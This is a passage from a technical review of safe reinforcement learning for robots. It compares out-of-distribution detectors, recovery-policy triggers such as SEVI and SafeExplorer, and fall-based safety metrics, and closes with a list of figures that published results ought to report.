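The same team's *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six simulated systems, including HalfCheetah and Ant. Its new detector reached an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. When set to catch 95% of disturbed steps, the new detector also flagged 12.8% of undisturbed ones, compared with 22.0% for PEDM. A simpler version that only predicts forward in time did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, so the paper recommends that one.

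A false-alarm rate of 12.8% would still produce far more false alarms than correct ones if faults were rare. If one step in 1,000 were disturbed, 100,000 steps would produce 95 correct alarms and about 12,800 false ones. The benchmark used a stricter alarm threshold, which flagged about 5% of fault-free steps. A robot like the Go1, which acts 100 times a second, would then have about five false alarms a second during fault-free operation. Neither benchmark connected its detectors to a recovery policy, so they don't show how many accidents the alarms would prevent.

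### Separate limits for risk and uncertainty

SEVI does make that connection. Its critic estimates both risk and uncertainty for each action the main policy proposes, and the recovery policy takes over if either one reaches its limit:

takeover if risk ≥ τ_risk or uncertainty ≥ τ_unc

For inserting a USB connector into a motherboard, the limits are 0.65 for risk and 0.45 for uncertainty. An action with an estimated risk of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.5 triggers a takeover, because the low risk estimate is based on too little data. The two limits are on different scales, since risk is close to a probability and uncertainty is a variance on the log-odds scale that the critic uses internally.

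Before training, the developers chose both limits using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts held out of the critic's training data. They looked for the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions without accepting or rejecting nearly everything. Changing both limits by 20% altered the success rate by less than 9% on every task.

SEVI's recovery policy learned from demonstrations in which people steered the robot out of trouble by remote control, including 200 for the USB task. Its training rewards low estimated risk and keeps its actions close to the demonstrations. The reward does not include uncertainty, and the two limits apply only to the main policy's proposals. The recovery policy can therefore choose an action that looks safe only because the critic has little data on it, although staying close to the demonstrations makes this less likely.

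Each method was trained three times on a physical Franka arm, for three hours each time. Touching forbidden areas of the motherboard or pressing too hard counted as an unsafe event.

| Method | Unsafe events per run | Final success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recovery policy | 56 | 71% |
| Ordinary safety critic with recovery | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI with the risk limit only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI with both limits | 15 | 83% |

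The three protected methods used the same recovery policy, so the differences between them come from the trigger. Across the USB task and two simulated tasks, using both the risk and uncertainty limits led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than using the risk limit alone and 31.1% fewer than using the uncertainty limit alone.

The critic flagged 82% of unsafe USB attempts under familiar conditions, but only 57% after the researchers added new objects and rearranged the cables. Under the new conditions, it also wrongly flagged 9% of safe attempts, compared with 36% for the version with only a risk limit. This difference is odd because adding uncertainty as a second reason to intervene can only add alarms if everything else stays the same. The two versions probably also differed in their critics or risk limits, so uncertainty may not explain all of the improvement.

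### Combining the region with familiarity

A robot can be inside or outside the safe region, and in either case its state can be familiar or unfamiliar according to the familiarity score. The table below covers these four situations, where "familiar" means that the main policy has often acted in similar states.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the region | Leave the main policy in control and keep checking the estimated risk | Distrust a low risk estimate; slow down, stop or use a recovery policy tested in such conditions |
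| Outside the region | Let the recovery policy take over; consider a larger region if tests show that the main policy copes | Let the recovery policy take over, end the episode once the robot is stable, and save the state for study |

A distance trigger does not fire in an unfamiliar state inside the region. A Go1 standing level on ice is at distance zero even if it has little or no experience of ice. Switching to the recovery policy is not always the right response, since that policy may never have trained on ice either. If the robot is standing still, the safest choice may be to leave it there and call a person.

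A state outside the region is not an emergency if it is familiar, like those in the Go1's normal gait. If it is unfamiliar, the recovery policy's past success rate does not reliably predict whether a takeover will succeed, because that rate comes from takeovers that began in other kinds of states.

### How takeovers make states look familiar

The table depends on measuring the main policy's own experience, which an ordinary detector does not do. In the Go1 experiments of Daneshmand and colleagues, the recovery policy controlled roughly 2 million steps per run. A distance or density detector trained on every state in such a run would therefore score many states outside the region as familiar, even though the main policy had chosen none of the actions in them.

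In an experiment with SEVI, the researchers collected 200 attempts in which the arm got stuck between two ports on the motherboard, then trained critics on 20, 100 or all 200 of them. Uncertainty on 50 further attempts from the same spot fell with each increase in training data. A measure of how much data the critic has should behave this way, but it doesn't indicate which controller produced the data or whether the main policy could get out of that spot.

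The confusion is most dangerous while the trigger radius is growing. When the Go1's radius passes 0.10, the main policy takes over in states slightly beyond that distance, where only the recovery policy had acted before. A detector trained on the whole log would give these states a low score just when the main policy starts to act in them.

A detector that scores states and actions together can flag a proposed action that differs from the recovery policy's usual one, even in a familiar state. But if the main policy has learned to imitate the recovery policy, its proposals will look familiar too. Each may be close to an action that worked, but small differences can add up over a whole recovery, which the main policy has never had to complete.

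A more direct remedy is to record which controller chose each action and train a separate detector only on the main policy's steps. With a distance trigger, that detector has no data from outside the current region, so it should score most states well beyond the boundary as unfamiliar. The trigger already catches those states, so the detector is useful mainly after each increase in the radius. Its score then stays high in the newly included states until the main policy has acted in them.

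## How triggers and metrics change the safety verdict

Whether a training run looks safe can depend on the measure used. In one set of runs on Walker2D, the simulated two-legged robot, Daneshmand and colleagues recorded a recovery rate of 0.000 late in training, which suggests that the main policy no longer needed the recovery policy. Yet the robot fell an average of 33,840 times per run, almost as often as with PPO and no recovery policy (37,954).

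### A trigger that missed most falls

The contradiction came from the trigger, which measured the distance from a normal stance as

distance = √((height − 1.25)² + pitch²)

with height in metres and pitch in radians. The formula treats a metre of height as equal to a radian of tilt, but the robot counts as fallen once it sinks 0.55 metres or pitches 2 radians (115 degrees). A robot that sinks without tilting is therefore only 0.55 from nominal when it falls. The trigger radius grew past that value during training, and from then on the robot could collapse without a takeover. At a radius of 0.6, the same trigger would still react very early to a robot that was tipping over, at 34 degrees.

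Across the runs with this formula, 61% of falls came in episodes where the trigger never fired. The recovery policy itself was effective, rescuing the robot from 96 to 99% of dangerous states in offline tests at every trigger distance. The faulty trigger also made a poor recovery policy look nearly harmless. A policy that rescued the robot from only 58% of test states led to 1.1 to 1.45 times as many falls as PPO under this trigger, but three times as many under a trigger that activated it regularly.

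Daneshmand and colleagues corrected the formula by dividing each term by its distance from a fall:

distance = √(((height − 1.25)/0.55)² + (pitch/2)²)

Falls from sinking and falls from pitching now both happen at a distance of about 1. A radius of 0.3 triggers a takeover when the robot has sunk 16.5 centimetres or pitched 34 degrees, which is 30% of the way to a fall in either direction. The best radius tested reduced falls to 9,634 per run. Wider radii led to more falls, and the widest reproduced the original failure.

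Even this nearly fourfold reduction depends on the metric, because the reward fell to 636, below PPO's, and was only 260 with the recovery policy switched off.

Developers can check for this fault before training by calculating the smallest distance at which a fall is possible. If the radius is larger than that, the trigger can miss falls. The published definitions give these values for the other three robots:

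| Robot | Smallest distance at a fall | Final radius | When the radius passes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.50 | 2.0 | About a quarter of the way through training |
| Ant | 0.45 | 0.41 | Never |
| Go1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | About a fifth of the way through training |

HalfCheetah's trigger stops working altogether at a radius of 1.65, but it can miss a collapse in height long before the radius reaches that value. For most of the run, the Go1's trigger can miss a collapse in which the body stays level. How often a trigger misses a collapse depends on how the robot tends to fall, so the log should record whether the trigger fired before each fall.

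### How the radius changes the size of the benefit

A tighter radius is not always safer. Daneshmand and colleagues also trained the Go1 with radii that stayed fixed for the whole run:

| Fixed radius | Falls | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0375 | 2,010 | 2,852 |
| 0.075 | 390 | 5,409 |
| 0.1125 | 813 | 5,558 |
| 0.15 | 1,466 | 5,817 |

The tightest radius produced the most falls and the lowest reward, probably because the recovery policy was in control so often that the main policy learned slowly. The safest radius, 0.075, had fewer than half the falls of the growing radius in the main experiments (830), for almost the same reward (5,509). It is just below 0.08, at which the trigger can miss a level collapse, but that may be a coincidence because four values are too few to locate the optimum.

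A claim such as "21 times fewer falls" therefore applies to a particular radius. Daneshmand and colleagues ran SafeExplorer again with wider final radii, alongside new PPO runs:

| Robot | Main radius setting | Reduction in falls | Wider setting | Reduction in falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2.0 | 255-fold | 3.2 | 34-fold |
| Ant | 0.4 | 43-fold | 0.56 | 32-fold |
| Go1 | 0.15 | 21-fold | 2.2 | 1.6-fold |

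On the Go1, the wider trigger almost never fires, so SafeExplorer becomes nearly identical to PPO and the benefit disappears. The change on HalfCheetah is harder to interpret because fall counts vary widely between sets of runs, even with the same settings.

### Time outside the region as a substitute for falls

Falls are rare and expensive, so limiting time outside the safe region is an appealing alternative to limiting falls. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this by replacing the fall limit in the constrained solvers CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of five steps outside the final safe region per episode.

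On Ant, both solvers met the new limit, with CPO averaging 4.2 steps outside the region per episode and PPO-Lagrangian 3.5. But CPO fell at least 11,119 times and PPO-Lagrangian at least 8,384 times, compared with 866 for SafeExplorer. These are lower bounds because the runs did not log falls, so Daneshmand and colleagues reconstructed the counts from episode lengths.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both exceeded the limit on falls, but the region limit led to at least 13 times as many falls with CPO and more than twice as many with PPO-Lagrangian. The region limit was still the more successful design when judged by whether the solvers met their constraints.

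Ant's region ends so close to a fall that SafeExplorer's main policy, running alone, spent only about two steps outside for every fall. A limit of five steps outside the region can favour a quick fall over a slow recovery, because a fall ends the episode and stops the count. An agent that fell this quickly could fall in every episode and still stay well under the limit, while one that stumbled out of the region and took 20 steps to regain its balance would break the limit without falling.

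The results on the other robots were no more reassuring. On HalfCheetah the region contains every state short of a fall, so the limit had no effect. On the Go1 both solvers slightly exceeded the limit, at 5.9 and 5.1 steps, and fell at least 66,747 and 10,208 times respectively. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by only 2% but had at least 12 times as many falls as SafeExplorer.

### Charging for the recovery policy's own falls

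SafeExplorer's headline figures cover only the period after the main policy begins to train. Before that, the recovery policy fell 168 times on HalfCheetah, 17,723 times on Ant and 5,469 times on the Go1 during its own training. On Ant, that is about 20 times as many falls as in the protected run that followed.

If one recovery policy serves n training runs, each run's fair share of the earlier falls is the total divided by n:

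reduction = PPO's falls / (SafeExplorer's falls + recovery policy's training falls / n)

For a single run on Ant, this gives 37,600/(866 + 17,723), or 2.0. The table shows how reuse changes the result.

| Runs sharing the recovery policy | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.3-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 10 | 121-fold | 14-fold | 13-fold |
| 40 | 200-fold | 29-fold | 18-fold |
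| Pretraining falls ignored | 255-fold | 43-fold | 21-fold |

The row for 40 runs matches the number of runs in the study that used recovery policies. The first row applies to a team that wants to train one robot once, but even its figures are slightly too favourable. Pretraining continued after the version of the recovery policy that Daneshmand and colleagues used was saved, and the table leaves out the later falls. Including them lowers the single-run figures to 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6.

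Whether to count the pretraining falls depends on where they happen. If the recovery policy trains in simulation and the main policy trains on a real robot, the pretraining falls don't break anything, and the last row better reflects hardware damage. However, a team whose simulator is good enough to train a recovery policy may also be able to train the main policy there. Ignoring pretraining falls therefore makes the most sense when balancing is easy to simulate but the task is hard to simulate.

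Counting pretraining falls makes less difference when protected training still involves many falls. Walker2D's recovery policy fell 1,027 times in pretraining, but including those falls only reduces the single-run benefit of the rescaled trigger from 3.9-fold to 3.6-fold.

### Total falls, falls before success and fall rates

Total falls measure the wear on a robot over a whole run, but the measured reduction in falls depends on when the run stops. When Daneshmand and colleagues doubled the training length, using the wider radii, the reduction compared with PPO grew from 34-fold to 49-fold on HalfCheetah but shrank from 32-fold to 20-fold on Ant.

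*Falls before success* counts only the falls that happen before the agent learns the task. Daneshmand and colleagues define success as the point where the average recent reward reaches a threshold and stays there for a set period. SafeExplorer fell about 24 times on Ant and 154 times on the Go1 before success, out of 866 and 830 falls in total, so most of its falls came after it had learned the task. The smaller counts would matter to a developer who planned to stop training at that point, and the totals to one who planned to keep improving the policy.

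The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. On HalfCheetah, at a low threshold of 2,400 points, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all ten runs after about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine after about eight. At thresholds of 2,850 points and above, no method had both a higher success rate and fewer falls than SafeExplorer. At 4,800 points, SafeExplorer succeeded in only three runs, and the port that relabels actions and penalises takeovers succeeded in five. But SafeExplorer's successes came after 11 to 47 falls, compared with 80 to 698 for the port. Reporting results at several thresholds, as Daneshmand and colleagues do, makes it harder to pick one that favours a particular method.

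The verdict also depends on the rule for crossing the threshold. PPO succeeded in five of ten runs on the Go1 when its reward had to stay above the threshold, but in all ten when a single crossing was enough.

Falls per episode don't show how often a robot falls over time. An episode can contain at most one fall, so a robot that always falls after 100 steps and one that always falls after 900 steps both have a rate of one fall per episode. Over 16 million steps, the first would fall 160,000 times and the second about 17,800 times. Falls per step distinguish the two, but a step lasts longer on some robots than on others. One fall per 1,000 steps is a fall every 50 seconds on Ant and every 10 seconds on the Go1. Falls per hour of robot time are easier to compare across robots.

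### Inactive policies, failed runs and extreme counts

A robot can do well on any count of falls by doing very little. When Daneshmand and colleagues trained Ant with capped importance weights, it fell 2,066 times, compared with 4,682 times for the masked gradient under the same conditions. But its reward was 40% lower, and they attribute the lower count to a weaker policy rather than safer behaviour. Fall counts therefore need to be reported with the reward from the same runs.

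Counting falls before success raises a related problem when a run never succeeds. The Ant that stood almost still with its radius fixed at 0.1 never came near the success threshold of 2,250 points. Using the total falls from such failed runs would give this setting a score of four, better than SafeExplorer's 24. Leaving out failed runs would also mislead, because a method that succeeded once in ten attempts would be judged only on the successful run.

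Daneshmand and colleagues treat failed runs as *censored*, a term from survival statistics. If a run ends after 5,000 falls without success, they report 5,000 as a lower limit on the number of falls needed to succeed. They also report how many runs succeeded.

Fall counts are also *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few runs can have far more falls than the rest. In one set of ten Go1 runs with the relabelling port, the counts ranged from 523 to 6,916 with an average of 2,132, so one run accounted for about a third of all the falls. On HalfCheetah, the same port with the same settings averaged 1,298 falls in one set of ten runs and 2,852 in another.

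SafeExplorer's results vary in the same way. A second set of HalfCheetah runs with the main settings averaged 33 falls instead of 15.3. With 33 falls, the reduction from PPO's 3,899 would be 118-fold instead of 255-fold, below the published 95% interval of 148 to 491. SafeExplorer is clearly much safer than PPO on HalfCheetah in both sets, but the exact ratio is unreliable because its denominator is so small.

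A common remedy is the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This gives a more stable estimate of a typical run, but it discards the runs with the most falls, which matter most to someone who owns a single expensive robot. Publishing the number of falls in every run shows both the typical runs and the worst ones.

### When takeovers become the target

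Developers may also want to reduce takeovers as a goal in itself. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) point out that emergency interventions can involve sudden braking or high torques, which are uncomfortable for people nearby and strain the machine. Developers usually discourage interventions by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward each time one occurs.

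The right penalty for interventions was hard to set in a simulated task where a small robot had to reach the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 did not change how often the safety layer intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance collapsed.

The best penalty depends on the size of the other rewards, so it does not carry over between tasks. When Daneshmand and colleagues tried penalties of 0.3, 1 and 3 per recovery step on the Go1, the largest gave the fewest falls (2,314) and the highest reward (2,513). The Go1 can earn several points per step, so a penalty of 1 is fairly mild there. On Ant, none of the penalties produced a working policy.

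A fixed penalty for each intervention treats a slight correction and a complete reversal alike. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes an alternative for safety layers that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, in which the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two actions. Monitoring can also use this distance. A policy that needs 100 tiny corrections has a higher intervention count than one that needs ten complete reversals, but it may be much closer to acting safely by itself.

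Thumm and colleagues propose a second layer instead of a penalty. Their safety system calculates every position the robot and the obstacles could reach, and stops the robot if it can no longer verify that they will stay apart. The new layer acts before the emergency controller and checks further ahead. If a proposed movement might lead to an emergency stop, the layer either tries random alternatives until one passes the check or moves the target to a nearby safe point.

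Thumm and colleagues tested both versions of the extra layer on a simulated robot arm that reached for targets near a moving person. Without the layer, emergency interventions occurred in 2.5% of steps, and in up to 7.5% early in training. Either version cut the rate to about 0.25%, with little or no loss of performance. The researchers also tried a constrained solver that treated each intervention as a cost, but it never learned to do the task well with fewer interventions, even after an extensive search for better settings.

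This tenfold drop made the robot's movements smoother but not safer, because the emergency controller guarantees safety with or without the extra layer. The drop also doesn't show that the agent had improved, since the agent could keep proposing the same dangerous movements and the extra layer would correct them before the emergency controller had to act. Developers who count only emergency stops would miss those corrections.

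Improving the trigger can also reduce takeovers. Wagener and colleagues consider advantage-based rules that have a threshold of zero and achieve the best possible safety from the start. They prove that, among these, the rule built on the safest possible recovery policy gives the learner the most room to explore before an override. Two rules can therefore be equally safe but override the same main policy at different rates.

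Training a policy to minimise takeovers is riskier, because the training algorithm will exploit any gap in the trigger. With Walker2D's original distance formula and a wide radius, a robot that tipped over would incur a takeover penalty but one that sank straight down would not, so the penalty would favour the fall that the trigger cannot detect. Ending the episode after a fall adds to the problem, because the robot also avoids all later penalties.

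### What to report

A published result needs only a few extra figures to prevent most of these misreadings:

| Report | Error it prevents |
| --- | --- |
| The trigger formula, the radius throughout training and the smallest distance at which a fall is possible | Mistaking a disabled trigger for a policy that no longer needs help |
| The share of falls that happened without a takeover in the same episode | Blaming the recovery policy for falls that the trigger missed |
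| Falls as well as time outside the region | Accepting a policy that meets a region limit by falling quickly |
| The number, length and size of corrections from every protective layer | Crediting the agent when another layer has taken over the corrections |
| Total falls, robot time and reward from the same runs | Rewarding short experiments or inactive policies |
| Falls before success at several thresholds, with the number of runs that succeeded | Choosing a flattering threshold or leaving out failed runs |
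| The fall count of every run | Hiding a disastrous run behind an average, or trusting a ratio that a few runs determine |
| The recovery policy's training falls and the number of runs that share it | Treating the recovery policy as free |
| Return and falls of the final main policy with the recovery policy off | Crediting the main policy with the recovery policy's work |
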